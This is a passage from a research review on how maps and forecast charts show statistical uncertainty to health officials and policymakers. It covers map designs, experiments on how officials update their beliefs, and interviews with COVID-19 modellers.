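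Hiding a cluster is a fault only if the cluster is real, and several districts with unreliable rates can together provide strong evidence that it is. Suppose five neighbouring districts of 1,000 people each report 5 cases, and the national rate is 2 per 1,000. Chance alone would produce 5 or more cases in one such district about 5% of the time, so no single district is strong evidence. But the five districts together have 25 cases where 10 would be expected, which would happen by chance in a given group of five only about once in 21,000 times. A map that fades each district separately could hide this cluster.

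A texture would leave the cluster visible but mark every district in it as unreliable. Kronenfeld and Wong point out that readers cannot work out the uncertainty of a group of districts from symbols that describe each district alone. They also warn that a reader who scans a whole map for clusters considers a huge number of possible groups, some of which will look striking by chance, so a cluster found this way has to pass a stricter test than one chosen in advance.

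Kronenfeld and Wong propose a cartogram, a map that redraws each district so that its area is proportional to its population. A larger area on the map then represents more people, and so more evidence, whether it is one district or several combined. For a region chosen in advance that is small compared with the country, the population needed for a statistically significant result is about z²R(1 − R)/(r − R)², where r is the region's rate, R is the national rate and z is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. With a national rate of 2 per 1,000, a region with a rate of 3 would need about 5,400 people, and a region with a rate of 2.5 would need about 21,600. A legend could show these populations as areas. Kronenfeld and Wong demonstrated the method on leukaemia in California. One drawback is that readers would have to recognise their districts on a distorted map.

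Later research does not consistently favour textures. According to Kronenfeld and Wong, some studies found that people performed worse when uncertainty was laid over the data than when it was shown on a separate map, and others found the reverse. Textures are also hard to fit into small areas, such as the city districts where many people live.

Differences between tasks may explain some of this disagreement. Bell, Hoskins and colleagues (2006), in *Current practices in spatial analysis of cancer data*, list three kinds of question people ask of a health map: what the rate is in one place, where rates are high or low, and whether the pattern resembles that of another map. They caution that one map may not suit all three. Hatching could make it harder to match a single colour to the legend but still help a reader judge a regional pattern.

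### Colours that merge as uncertainty grows

Correll, Moritz and Heer (2018), in *Value-Suppressing Uncertainty Palettes*, tried to improve on maps that use colour for both the rate and its uncertainty. They proposed a palette with many colours for reliable estimates and few for unreliable ones. A map might use eight colours for districts with the most reliable estimates, four for the next group, then two, and a single neutral colour for the least reliable. Readers then cannot see a difference between two districts when the data are too weak to support one.

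In an online experiment, people gave more weight to uncertainty in their decisions with this palette than with a conventional two-variable colour map. Giving uncertainty more weight can also lead to worse decisions. In the clinic example, an official who avoided uncertain districts would not send a clinic to the small district with 5 cases, even though its 27% chance of a high rate justifies the cost.

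*The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation*, the review that favours hiding patterns that noise could explain, also objects that the designer sets the level of uncertainty at which colours merge, and so must know in advance which pattern the map should hide. That is a serious limitation in an outbreak, when nobody knows where the next cluster will appear.

Mason, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Colour Blinded by the Noise*, tested whether such maps hide patterns that chance could explain. They adapted the Ishihara test for colour blindness, in which people look for a digit among coloured dots. Each image had about 1,000 circles, about a fifth of which formed a digit. The circles in the digit had a different average value from the others, and each circle's value was uncertain.

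The experimenters varied the size of the difference and the amount of uncertainty, and drew every combination in five designs. One was an ordinary map of averages, one used two-variable colours, and one used a value-suppressing palette. The other two showed 50 random draws from each circle's distribution. The pixel version split each circle into small cells, each coloured by one draw. The transparent version overlaid the draws so that they blended into one colour.

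The 137 participants each looked at 125 images and either named the digit or reported seeing none. An ideal design would make the digit visible about as often as a statistical test would detect the difference. As expected, uncertainty had no effect on how often people saw the digit on the ordinary map. It also had no effect on the two-variable map, even though that map displayed the uncertainty. Someone who glances at such a map will therefore see chance patterns as clearly as real ones.

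The value-suppressing palette hid digits, but at the wrong times. At the highest level of uncertainty, it turned the whole image one colour, which hid even differences that a statistical test would have detected. The two designs based on random draws did best. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* reports that the visibility of the digits in these designs roughly matched the results of the statistical tests, although the digits were somewhat too faint when uncertainty was low and too visible when it was high.

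This result is encouraging for seeing clusters of small districts, because participants had to combine about 200 uncertain circles to see a digit. But all the circles in an image were equally uncertain, whereas the difficulty with health maps is that some districts have far better data than others. The images also had no legend or place names, and participants had no decision to make. A legend would have helped little with the transparent version, since the blended colours may not appear on it.

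### Choosing counties from disguised vaccination data

The map experiment closest to an outbreak used real COVID-19 vaccination data. Ndlovu, Shrestha and Harrison (2023), in *Taken By Surprise?*, recruited 300 people online and gave each person one of three interactive maps of American counties. The ordinary map showed rates. The "surprise" map showed how unexpected each county's rate was, which gives less prominence to extreme rates in small populations. The third map combined rate and surprise in a value-suppressing palette.

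In the main experiment, the researchers presented vaccination figures as sales of a product, because many comments in a pilot with 30 people had reflected personal beliefs and political affiliation. Participants chose the five best and five worst counties, or described where they would focus marketing. Another version of the experiment used poverty data, also presented as product sales.

For the vaccination data, the counties chosen by participants using the value-suppressing map had the highest rates, and those chosen with the ordinary map had the lowest. Participants using the surprise map tended to choose more populous counties. It is hard to judge which group chose best, because the most extreme rates often belong to small counties, and a health department with few outreach teams might do more good in a large county with a slightly better rate.

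The participants' comments are more informative about how they misread the maps. Many participants used only one or two of the three available figures (rate, surprise and population). Some assumed that darker green meant higher sales, as it would on an ordinary map, even though colour stood for something else on the surprise map. Some ignored small counties and looked mainly at big ones. In all three groups, a few people chose the best counties when asked for the worst, so some errors had nothing to do with how the map showed uncertainty.

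Disguising the data made it easier to compare the maps but removed the influence of prior opinions, which matters in practice. Officials who look at vaccination rates know the places and have opinions about why people there refuse vaccines. If such opinions swayed the pilot participants, they might also affect how an official interprets a district with weak data.

### Blurred symbols and trust

Srivastava, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps*, studied whether readers trust a map less when it shows uncertainty. Their maps had a circle in each American state, with larger circles for higher values. They used blur to show uncertainty because earlier research had found it intuitive.

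Of the 161 participants, 82 saw six maps with sharp circles. The other 79 saw six maps with circles at three levels of blur. On each of these maps, about 70% of the states had the same level of blur. The topics included binge drinking, housing and crime. Participants rated how well 12 adjectives, such as "accurate", "reliable" and "honest", described each map on a seven-point scale.

Showing uncertainty reduced the odds of a higher trust rating by 63%. The ratings themselves changed less than that figure may suggest. A typical participant who would rate half of the sharp maps above a certain score would rate about 27% of the blurred maps above it. Among people who saw blurred maps, the odds of a higher rating were 53% lower for maps dominated by moderate uncertainty and 68% lower for maps dominated by high uncertainty, both compared with maps dominated by low uncertainty.

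Trust ratings for maps dominated by low uncertainty did not differ significantly from those for sharp maps. Srivastava and colleagues describe the low-uncertainty maps as trust-neutral, but the data do not rule out a substantial loss of trust. The estimated odds of a higher rating were 39% lower than for sharp maps, and the p-value of 0.24 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 73% lower to 38% higher. Participants who were shown blurred maps saw all three levels of uncertainty, so the contrast may have made the low-uncertainty maps look better than they would alone.

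Trust fell most on adjectives about accuracy, such as "error-free" and "correct". Ratings of "fair" and "honest" did not differ significantly between the groups. This is partly reassuring for a health agency, because readers seem to have doubted the numbers more than they doubted the people who published them. Doubting uncertain numbers is reasonable, and trust is a poor measure of whether people read a display correctly.

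The experiment cannot show whether people doubted only the numbers marked as uncertain. The researchers assigned levels of uncertainty to states at random, within limits that kept the regions balanced, and asked participants to rate the map as a whole. A reader who distrusted every state because a few were blurred would have given the same kind of answer as one who distrusted only the blurred states.

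### Fading towards the average in the Australian Cancer Atlas

The Australian Cancer Atlas, an interactive website launched in 2018, covers 2,148 small areas. It compares cancer diagnoses and survival in each area with the national average, using blue for low values, yellow for values near the average and red for high ones. Duncan, Cramb and colleagues (2019) explain in *Development of the Australian Cancer Atlas* that the statistical model first smooths the estimates using information from neighbouring areas, which pulls them towards a local or national average, especially where few people live.

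For each area, the model calculates the probability that the true value is above or below the national average. If the evidence for a difference is weak, the website fades the area's colour to yellow. The legend expresses this as "likely" or "unlikely" to be different from the average. Goodwin, Saunders and colleagues (2024), in *Designing the Australian Cancer Atlas*, report that the team also considered fading to grey. They preferred yellow because grey already marked areas that had no estimate or that the user had filtered out, and because yellow was simple to interpret.

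That interpretation suits the atlas's aim of finding areas that differ from the rest of the country, but yellow can mean either that an area is close to average or that nobody knows whether it is. In the table of four districts, the two with a raw rate of 2 would both be yellow if the national average were 2. Under the table's simple model, the 80% credible interval would run from 1.8 to 2.2 per 1,000 in the large district and from 1.2 to 2.8 in the small one. The small district with 5 cases would be partly faded because its chance of being above average is only 79%. An official who took the fading as reassurance would not send the mobile clinic, although the district's chance of having a rate above 3 is high enough to justify sending it.

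Atlas users can find the missing information by clicking on an area and opening a chart of its full distribution, with 60% and 80% credible intervals. The team decided just before the launch to hide this chart by default because it could confuse people at first. Users can also switch off the fading, which is on by default because of feedback from focus groups.

The team consulted an unusually wide range of people over 21 months. In the first four focus groups, 24 people discussed how they interpreted different disease maps. Health practitioners and policymakers considered uncertainty essential for understanding the estimates. Members of the public thought it was probably useful but said they would not look at it. Cancer patients and their carers knew a surprising amount about uncertainty. Later groups of 15 to 20 people commented on detailed mock-ups.

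This feedback shows which features people wanted and which confused them, and it led to improvements such as guided tours that explain the charts. It does not show how many users would interpret a faded area correctly, because nobody scored their answers. As the influenza experiment of October 2020 suggested, approval of a display is weak evidence that people understand it. The atlas's popularity is also weak evidence, because many of the more than 62,000 users that Goodwin and colleagues count could have misread it.

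### Low risk or unknown risk

None of these experiments directly tested whether readers think a faded district has low risk or unknown risk. But some participants in Ndlovu and colleagues' study read the colours as plain sales rates, as on an ordinary map, even where the colours stood for something else. On a map where darker shades mean more disease, people with that habit might think a faded district is safe. Hatching avoids this mistake because it leaves the colour unchanged, although a reader could still dismiss the district as having bad data.

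Little of the wider literature concerns health maps. Of the 34 publications that Kinkeldey and colleagues reviewed, only four concerned health research, medical imaging or disease reporting. Half of the laboratory studies had 31 participants or fewer, and the participants' expertise was often unclear. The review also left out decision tasks, so its findings cover whether people can read uncertainty from a map but not how they would act on it.

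Confusing low risk with unknown risk can do more harm on an outbreak map than on a cancer map. A cancer atlas combines cases over five or ten years, and two cases in a small area are usually noise around a stable rate, but two cases of measles in a village may be the start of an epidemic. A district may also have recorded few cases because it has done few tests. Fading that district would draw attention away from it, even though its weak data are a reason to send a testing team.

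An experiment could settle how people read such districts. It would show officials two districts that look alike on an ordinary map, one with a well-measured low rate and one with almost no testing. Each official would see the second district either hatched, faded, or in grey with the label "too little testing to tell", then estimate the risk in both districts and choose where to send a testing team. Bell and colleagues recommend a simpler test for any health map, in which likely users answer questions about it before publication.

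## Experiments with policymakers

Experimenters seldom get to test officials. Brennen and colleagues, for example, designed their tool for CDC analysts but tested it on online workers. The few experiments on people who make or advise on policy mostly concern development aid, climate change and local government, and none of those described here used an outbreak chart. Some measured participants' beliefs before and after they saw an estimate.

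### How far an estimate should move a belief

Suppose an official expects an outreach programme to raise vaccination rates by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 5. A study then estimates the effect at 20. The official should give the study a weight equal to the variance of the prior divided by the sum of that variance and the study's squared standard error. If the standard error is 5, the weight is 25/(25 + 25), or 50%, and the official's expectation should rise to 15. If the standard error is 15, the weight is 25/(25 + 225), or 10%, and the expectation should rise only to 11.

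An official who moves to 15 in both cases shows variance neglect, giving an estimate nearly the same weight however wide its interval is. One who moves to 14 after the precise study and 12 after the imprecise one shows a partial bias, reacting to the difference in precision half as much as they should. To detect the bias, an experimenter has to know how sure each person was beforehand, as the economist Eva Vivalt explains in *Variance neglect*, an account of her research with Aidan Coville.

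Overreaction is a different error. Someone who moves to 18 and 14 has moved too far both times but has correctly allowed for the difference in precision.

### Development officials and interval width

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested 400 people connected with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. They met most participants at workshops or at the banks' headquarters. About 85 were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers or practitioners, mainly from the banks and aid agencies. No ministers took part, but senior officials often rely on briefings from people like these participants.

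Participants considered hypothetical cash transfers and school meals in a place where 90% of children were enrolled in school. They used sliders to spread probability over the possible effects on enrolment, from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 10. They then saw a bar chart of two new study results and set the sliders again. Some charts had no intervals, some had intervals extending 2 points either side of each result, and some had intervals extending 3 points.

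The evidence for variance neglect was mixed. The effect was statistically significant in only one of three analyses, the one limited to participants whose estimates moved between 0% and 100% of the way to the new results. A second analysis with looser limits showed an effect in the same direction, and a third, which used all 349 usable answers, showed one in the opposite direction, but neither was statistically significant. The bias was clearer among about 1,000 online workers, where it appeared in all three analyses.

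The significant result implies a large bias. With a typical prior from the experiment, and assuming 95% intervals, a perfect reader would give the two studies a combined weight of about 73% if the intervals were narrow and 55% if they were wide, a difference of 18 percentage points. The result suggests that participants' weights differed by only about 6 points.

The design made this hard to measure. The average of the two studies was only half a point above or below the effect the participant had first stated, so a perfect reader's belief would have moved by about 0.37 points with narrow intervals and 0.27 with wide ones. That is a difference of a tenth of a point on a scale divided into whole points, and small slips with the sliders could have hidden it. Only 55% of the calculated weights were between 0% and 100%. Study results much further from the prior, such as a result of 20 when the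 participant expected 10, would have given a better test.

Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias among policymakers, practitioners and researchers. However, the estimated difference between policymakers and online workers had a margin of error of about 27 percentage points, larger than the 18-point difference expected from a perfect reader. The experiment therefore cannot show whether policymakers read intervals better or worse than other people.

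The evidence that people respond more to good news was stronger. When the new results were better than participants expected, the odds that they moved more than halfway towards them were about twice as high as when the results were worse. This difference was significant in four of six analyses. Policymakers initially expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain, although they knew less about the programmes. As a group, their expectations resembled the results of real studies of cash transfers, so they were not clearly too optimistic on average, but many may have been too sure of their own figure.

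These errors could add up. In a simulation based on the experiment, a typical participant who had read six studies would expect an effect of 4.5 points, whereas a perfect reader would expect 4.1. The participant's 95% credible interval would be 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

### Money, sample sizes and extra detail

Participants paid more attention to interval width when they were allocating money. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 of them to divide real funds among cash transfers, school meals and further research, and later carried out one randomly chosen person's allocation. The intervals for cash transfers extended either 2 or 5 points on each side of the estimate, a clearer contrast than in the test of beliefs. On average, participants gave cash transfers 36% of the money. Wide intervals lowered that share by 8 percentage points and raised the share for research by 6.

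These participants clearly noticed the intervals, but the experiment does not show whether they reacted too much or too little. Paying for more research is sensible if the decision can wait, which it often cannot in an outbreak.

Vivalt and Coville also used a question about temperature to test whether extra detail changes how people respond to an estimate. Adding a confidence interval made almost no difference to how far participants moved towards the estimate. Adding the range of the middle half of the distribution as well increased the weight they gave it by about eight percentage points. This increase is not necessarily an improvement, since readers can give an estimate too much weight.

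In a follow-up experiment, online workers bid tokens for the results of studies that differed in precision. Better information helped them win a bonus, so Vivalt and Coville could calculate what each result should have been worth to them. The table shows average bids for the most and least precise studies, for each way the experimenters described precision.

| Description of precision | Most precise study | Least precise study | Difference |
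|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval | 22.4 | 17.4 | 5.0 |
| 99% interval | 24.0 | 18.5 | 5.5 |
| Sample size | 25.9 | 14.6 | 11.3 |
| What a perfect reader would bid | 39.8 | 4.9 | 34.9 |

Participants bid more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval from an equally precise study. They may have taken the higher percentage as a sign of quality, much as readers of COVID-19 forecasts trusted a band more when it was labeled 95% instead of 25%. Participants responded better to sample sizes than to intervals, but even then their bids varied only a third as much as they should have.

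### Households that revise or ignore

In a preliminary paper, *State-Dependent Sticky Expectations*, Eva, Lamla and Pfajfar (2025) examined how members of the public respond to the precision of forecasts. They asked American households in December 2022 and German households in August 2023 what inflation they expected over the next year. Some then saw the average forecast of professional economists, either alone or with a narrow or wide band showing how much the economists disagreed.

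On average, households moved their answers less towards the forecast when the band was wide, as they should. But this was mostly because fewer of them changed their answers at all. Those who did change their answers moved them about as far with a wide band as with a narrow one.

The average belief can therefore be right even if no individual's is. For example, 100 officials might expect an effect of 10 and see the imprecise estimate of 20. If 90 ignore it and ten adopt it completely, their average belief is 11, which is the right answer, but each official believes either 10 or 20. Something similar may have happened in the World Bank experiment, where the weights clustered near 0% and 100%. This matters for outbreak decisions because a single minister may ignore the estimate or adopt it completely.

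Households that saw the forecast without an uncertainty band changed their views about as much as those that saw a narrow band. If officials respond similarly, leaving the band off a chart could make a poor forecast as persuasive as a good one.

The households were also more likely to revise when the forecast was above their own expectation, which for inflation is bad news. The development participants responded more to good news, but their good news was also a higher number. Perhaps people respond more to high numbers than to low ones, whether or not they are welcome. An experiment could test this by describing the same outbreak forecast to some officials as beds occupied and to others as beds free.

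### Large effects and weak evidence

*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports that local officials pay far more attention to the size of an effect than to the quality of the evidence for it. In November 2025, 1,713 employees of American cities and counties compared pairs of hypothetical programmes for housing, public safety or staff wellbeing. A table described each pair using 15 features, which the researchers varied at random, and participants chose which programme, if any, to recommend.

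A large effect made a recommendation 28 percentage points more likely than no effect did. Statistical significance, which the table expressed in words or with p-values, standard errors or 95% intervals, added only 4 points. Increasing the sample from 20 people to 5,000 added 3 points, although this typically makes an estimate about 16 times as precise. Sample sizes may therefore help officials less than the bidding experiment suggests, at least when they are one row in a long table.

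Some of this indifference may be reasonable. In one example from the experiment, the 95% interval for a programme's effect on the eviction rate ran from a fall of 3.95 percentage points to a rise of 0.95. The result is not statistically significant, but for a reader with no prior expectation, the chance that the programme reduces evictions is nearly 90%, so it could be worth trying if it is cheap.

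Participants also rated the evidence for a programme as more rigorous when the effect was large, even if nothing else had changed, which is harder to justify. An official who does this might find a projection more credible because it is alarming. However, only 0.7% of the people invited took part, and those with little interest in research may have been less likely to respond.

*Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) shows that officials can also underreact to the size of an effect. Toma and Bell recruited 191 American federal employees who worked with evidence, 23% of them in the Department of Health and Human Services. Participants read about programmes that differed in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether they changed a final outcome or only a step towards it. For each programme, participants gave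 the highest cost at which they would support funding it.

The policymakers valued a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as much. The elasticity was 0.33, meaning that a 1% increase in impact raised the value they placed on a programme by about 0.33%. Among 500 members of the public, the elasticity was 0.21, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

Two aids made officials more sensitive to impact. Showing two versions of a programme side by side raised the elasticity to 0.59, so a tenfold increase in impact roughly quadrupled the value officials put on a programme. A calculator that converted total cost into annual cost per person helped raise it to 0.53. Both worked mainly by lowering the value officials put on weak programmes. Changing the layout changed officials' answers, so those answers can't be fully explained by good reasons to care about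 things other than impact, though officials may have had some.

Nobody in this experiment saw an interval, so the results do not show that the aids would reduce variance neglect. Based on the results, an agency could test putting a precise and an imprecise forecast side by side, or calculating the chance of a bed shortage instead of leaving officials to infer it from a fan chart.

### Climate negotiators and model forecasts

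The test of policymakers closest to outbreak forecasting took place at the 2015 Paris climate conference, COP21. *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (Bosetti, Weber and colleagues) compared 217 policymakers recruited there, more than half of them active negotiators, with 140 business students. Participants first gave the probability that global warming by 2100 would fall in each of four ranges. They then saw forecasts from several climate models for one path of future emissions and gave probabilities for that path.

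Each participant saw one of three charts. All three had a box covering 90% of the models' forecasts and a line at the average. The first had nothing else, the second added dots for models outside the box, and the third added a dot for every model.

Most policymakers moved towards the forecasts, but they generally stayed closer to their original beliefs. About 19% adopted the forecasts almost exactly, and 18% did not change any of their four probabilities. The students started with similar beliefs and moved further. Policymakers who saw a dot for every model ended up closer to the forecasts in three of the four temperature ranges. The type of chart made no clear difference to the students, so testing the charts only on students would have missed this benefit.

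Bosetti and colleagues treat adopting the forecasts as the rational response for anyone without special knowledge of climate models. But only the second question specified a path of emissions, so a negotiator who doubted that countries would follow it might have read the chart correctly and still kept the original answer. Negotiators may also have been reluctant to depart from their country's position. The experiment could not test for variance neglect because everyone saw equally uncertain forecasts.

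The policymakers in Paris seem to have revised their views too little, while the typical participant in the World Bank experiment revised theirs too much. This may be because the climate policymakers had firm views on a subject they knew well, while many of the development officials were judging programmes they knew little about. During an outbreak, an epidemiologist might respond like the climate policymakers, and a newly appointed minister like the development officials.

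Reading the chart may be the easier part. *Anchors aweigh?*, by McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, reports a Bank of England experiment in which members of the public and expert audiences understood fan charts well. Of the five display types tested, fan charts were the best at showing both the expected value and the uncertainty.

### What might change in an outbreak

In *A randomized comparison between league tables and funnel plots*, Anell, Hagberg and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned health-care decision-makers to see cancer-care data in one of the two displays. They asked whether the decision-makers would intervene, request more information or do nothing at each of 12 to 16 hospitals. A league table ranks the hospitals, while a funnel plot shows how much variation to expect by chance, which is greater for small hospitals. A similar trial could test health officials on outbreak maps by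 offering them the same three choices for each district.

Such a trial would also need to vary how much time officials have, since they often have little during an outbreak and none of these experiments randomly assigned deadlines. Toma and Bell found no link between how long officials took and how sensitive they were to impact, but some may have taken longer because they were confused rather than careful. Officials were more sensitive to impact when they saw programmes from their own field, which suggests that familiarity could partly make up for a lack of time.

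Officials in an outbreak also see new estimates every week, and small errors in reading them can accumulate. Suppose an official starts with an expectation of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, then sees four independent estimates, each with a standard error of 15. If the official treats each standard error as 5, his or her own standard deviation will fall to 2.2, when it should be 4.2. Because of this overconfidence, the official will give a fifth and much better estimate, with a standard error that really is 5, a weight of 17% instead of 41%.

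Repetition could also help, because officials can compare last week's forecast with what happened, and participants in these experiments could not. In the household study, people who had recently heard news about inflation gave much less weight to a forecast with a wide band than to one with a narrow band, while those who had heard none gave the two about equal weight. Following a subject may teach people to notice precision, though people who follow the news may differ in other ways. Practice with a good display may not be enough, since Toma and Bell's officials were no more sensitive after using an aid than before. Disappointment can also discourage officials from seeking more evidence. Briscese and List (2024) found that policymakers lowered their expectations of a programme after seeing the evidence, and then wanted fewer experiments.

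Advisers could weigh the evidence for a minister. Vivalt and Coville cite earlier studies in which group discussion, training in statistics and decision aids each had some success in improving how officials update their beliefs. *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* describes a process for urgent outbreak decisions that combines several models with steps to limit cognitive bias. But advisers help only if they understand the models. *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* reports a survey of people involved in COVID-19 policy, in which 47% of respondents from low- and lower-middle-income countries said colleagues did not understand the modelling methods, compared with 3% in high-income countries.

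## What officials and modellers report in interviews and surveys

Because few experiments have tested officials on outbreak charts, much of the advice to modellers comes from asking people what worked. In *Visual preferences for communicating modelling*, Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 people who had worked on national responses to COVID-19 in 12 countries and Hong Kong. Fifteen were modellers, three were scientific advisers and nine were policymakers or senior officials. In interviews of about an hour between April 2023 and May 2024, the participants described which charts had worked and which people had misunderstood. In three of the 13 places only modellers took part, so the evidence on how officials there read the charts is second-hand.

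### Bands too wide to use

All the interviewees agreed that uncertainty was the hardest thing to communicate. Advisers in New Zealand called charts with extremely wide intervals "crayon diagrams", because someone could have drawn them with a crayon. Decision-makers in Hong Kong and mainland China found wide intervals confusing and often asked for estimates they could act on. One respondent thought that intervals around predictions were important in academic work but not in policy.

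A forecast with a wide band can still be enough to make a decision. In the hospital example, where capacity was 50, the four-week forecast of 18 to 88 admissions justified opening the surge ward. The one-week forecast, which had the same median but a narrower band, did not. A modeller who narrowed the four-week band to satisfy officials could therefore keep a needed ward closed. It is better to leave the band unchanged and add the probability that matters for the decision.

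The interviewees also suggested putting a range for a total, such as hospital admissions over six months, beside the chart. Officials cannot work out this range from weekly bands, because adding up the upper edges assumes that every week turns out badly. If four weeks each had an interval of 20 to 60 and their errors were independent, the total would have an interval of 120 to 200, whereas adding up the edges would give 80 to 240.

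### Whether to draw a central line

Many modelling teams stopped showing a median because people focused on its exact values and missed the overall message. "We refused to show anyone a median!" one interviewee told Hadley and colleagues. A French team used lower or higher estimates instead, to draw attention to the range.

Modellers in New Zealand tried several designs and settled on showing 10 to 15 simulated epidemic curves, chosen more or less at random from within a band. They felt this showed the possible variation better than a single curve. Australian modellers also laid sampled curves over their intervals. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* says this helped to stop readers from mistaking the edges of the interval for possible courses of the epidemic.

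Showing so few curves can mislead in other ways. If a severe type of epidemic has a 5% probability, a random sample of ten curves will leave it out 60% of the time, and a sample of 15 will do so 46% of the time. The spread of the curves also varies by chance. For a bell-shaped forecast, the gap between the highest and lowest of ten random curves on a given date typically varies by about a quarter from one sample to the next. An official who compares this week's chart with last week's could mistake this variation for a change in uncertainty. Keeping the interval behind the curves, as the Australian modellers did, makes this mistake less likely.

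In South Korea, researchers showed the government several estimates during the Delta wave, and officials had trouble telling whether the epidemic was growing or shrinking. For the Omicron wave, the researchers switched to a single best-estimate curve. The way advice reached the government may have added to the officials' difficulty. *How does policy modelling work in practice?* (Hadley, Rich and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from the same interviews, reports that South Korean modelling teams worked in isolation from one another and that an influential infectious-disease specialist relayed their findings.

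The two experiences do not directly contradict each other, because the South Korean researchers replaced several estimates with one, whereas the other teams removed a line from a range. Officials who take a median too literally need to see the range, and those who cannot find the trend need to know its direction. A chart could show both by placing sampled curves under a sentence such as "there is a 70% chance that admissions will rise".

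Experiments have not settled the dispute. In *Striking a Balance*, lay readers who saw only an average line gave ranges that were much too narrow. This is a good reason not to show a line alone, but it does not show that a line inside a band does any harm. *Visualizing epidemiological models for policy* (Hadley, Holliman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a mean curve with bands may be less useful than a chart that highlights unlikely but very damaging epidemics. Such a chart would suit decisions where a shortage would do far more harm than spending money to prevent it, but in the ward example it could lead officials to prepare for outcomes too unlikely to justify the expense.

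### Capacity lines and familiar quantities

Some teams drew a horizontal line on their charts, most often to mark the number of intensive-care beds. Readers then do not have to remember the capacity and can see roughly when demand might exceed it. They still have to decide which part of the forecast must cross the line before they act, which depends, as in the ward example, on the cost of acting and the loss it prevents.

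Australian forecasters drew a threshold line at the intensive-care occupancy of an earlier Omicron wave. They also added a table showing the probability of exceeding that threshold at some point during the forecast period, which readers cannot work out from weekly uncertainty bands.

Interviewees also wanted the vertical axis to stay the same from chart to chart. In Canada, though, policymakers struggled at first with curves that rose off the top of the chart during exponential growth, and commentators suggested that this made the modelling less credible. A logarithmic axis, on which each step multiplies the value by the same amount, would keep such curves on the chart. The COVID-19 Multi-Model Comparison Collaboration's *Guidance on use of modelling for policy responses to COVID-19* (2020), written mainly for low- and middle-income countries, warns against logarithmic axes. It cites an experiment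 by Romano and colleagues in which about 2,000 Americans saw COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. Those who saw the logarithmic axis understood the chart less well.

A logarithmic axis also changes how an uncertainty band looks. On an ordinary axis, the hospital's four-week band extends 48 admissions above the median and 22 below it. On a logarithmic axis, the two halves look equally long, so a reader could underestimate how large a surge might be.

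Interviewees in Uganda and the United Kingdom reported that policymakers understood doubling times more easily than the reproduction number, because they did not have to remember that an epidemic grows when the number is above one. But a doubling time is awkward to show with an interval. Suppose cases are growing by 2% a day, with a 95% interval from −1% to 5%. The best estimate of the doubling time is 35 days, and the interval runs from doubling every 14 days, through no growth, to halving every 69 days. An agency that prefers doubling times for its headline may still need to plot the growth rate to show the uncertainty.

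### Retelling a chart within government

A forecast may pass through more than one person before it reaches a minister. Hadley and colleagues call the later steps "re-translation". In South Africa, for example, a council of cabinet ministers chaired by the president reviewed modelling and recommendations from the health ministry. Several of the interviewees in Hadley and colleagues' study cared whether a non-modeller could explain a chart to the next person.

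Senior officials often receive a qualitative message, such as whether infections in a region will be high, medium or low. Intermediaries said they steered officials away from the exact height of the peak and towards the shape of the curve, the best and worst cases, and the factors that would lead to each.

The meaning of an uncertainty range can change as people pass it on. An adviser who sees the hospital's four-week forecast might write "about 40 admissions, with a 95% range of 18 to 88". A senior official might shorten this to "about 40, but possibly 88", and the minister might hear that admissions could reach 88. Each statement is true, but the minister cannot tell that the chance of more than 88 is only 2.5%. If the adviser had written "a 29% chance of more than 50 admissions", the official would have had to drop either the number or the probability to shorten it, and the loss would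 have been easier to notice.

Some governments placed modellers closer to decision-makers. Japan's health ministry brought modellers in-house during the first wave, and Kenya's modelling review team sat within the national COVID-19 task force. This lets officials ask modellers what an uncertainty band means, but the interviews do not show whether it improved their understanding.

### Differences between richer and poorer countries

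*Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* combines an online survey, open from September 2024 to March 2025, with 13 interviews, 11 of which the researchers analysed. Of the 143 people who enrolled in the survey, 105 said they had been involved in COVID-19 policy discussions, across 46 countries. The table shows what gave respondents confidence in a forecast, by the income level of the country where they worked.

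| Source of confidence | High income (25 people) | Upper-middle (12) | Lower-middle (35) | Low income (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit presentation of uncertainty | 72% | 83% | 34% | 23% |
| Knowledge of the modellers' earlier work | 76% | 75% | 63% | 62% |
| Direct interaction with the modellers | 68% | 92% | 54% | 46% |

In the two richer country groups, 28 of 37 respondents said explicit uncertainty gave them confidence, compared with 15 of 48 in the two poorer ones. This difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. But the individual groups are small. The 23% for low-income countries represents three people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 50%.

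The interviews suggest that people in poorer countries relied more on who had made the forecast. Another possible reason they named intervals less often as a source of confidence is that they received fewer of them. Respondents in poorer countries were much less likely to report that forecasts came with uncertainty bounds. The table therefore does not show that officials in poorer countries would rather not see uncertainty.

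The figures quoted earlier from the survey's abstract, on colleagues who did not understand the modelling methods, need correcting because they do not match the detailed results. The abstract gives 47% for the two poorer groups of countries and 3% for high-income countries. The detailed results give 6 of 19 respondents (32%) in low-income countries, 11 of 50 (22%) in lower-middle-income countries and 5 of 33 (15%) in high-income countries. The combined share for the two poorer groups is 25%, and the difference from high-income countries could easily be due to chance.

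The abstract seems to have mixed up two questions. Asked about their own understanding, 4 of 19 respondents in low-income countries (21%), 13 of 50 in lower-middle-income countries (26%) and 1 of 33 in high-income countries (3%) said that they had not understood the methods. The 47% may come from adding 21% and 26%, although the combined share is 25%. The gap between richer and poorer countries is statistically significant, but people may be reluctant to admit not understanding something. In high-income countries, five respondents said that colleagues had not understood the methods, while only one said this about themselves.

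Two interviewees described their choices as yes-or-no. One policymaker needed to know whether to order more tests or approve vaccine purchases, and had less use for detailed estimates. An official in Iceland similarly said that decision-makers wanted to know whether things would get twice as bad, half as bad or stay about the same. Uncertainty still matters for a yes-or-no decision, because the right answer depends on whether the probability of a shortage is above the threshold for acting.

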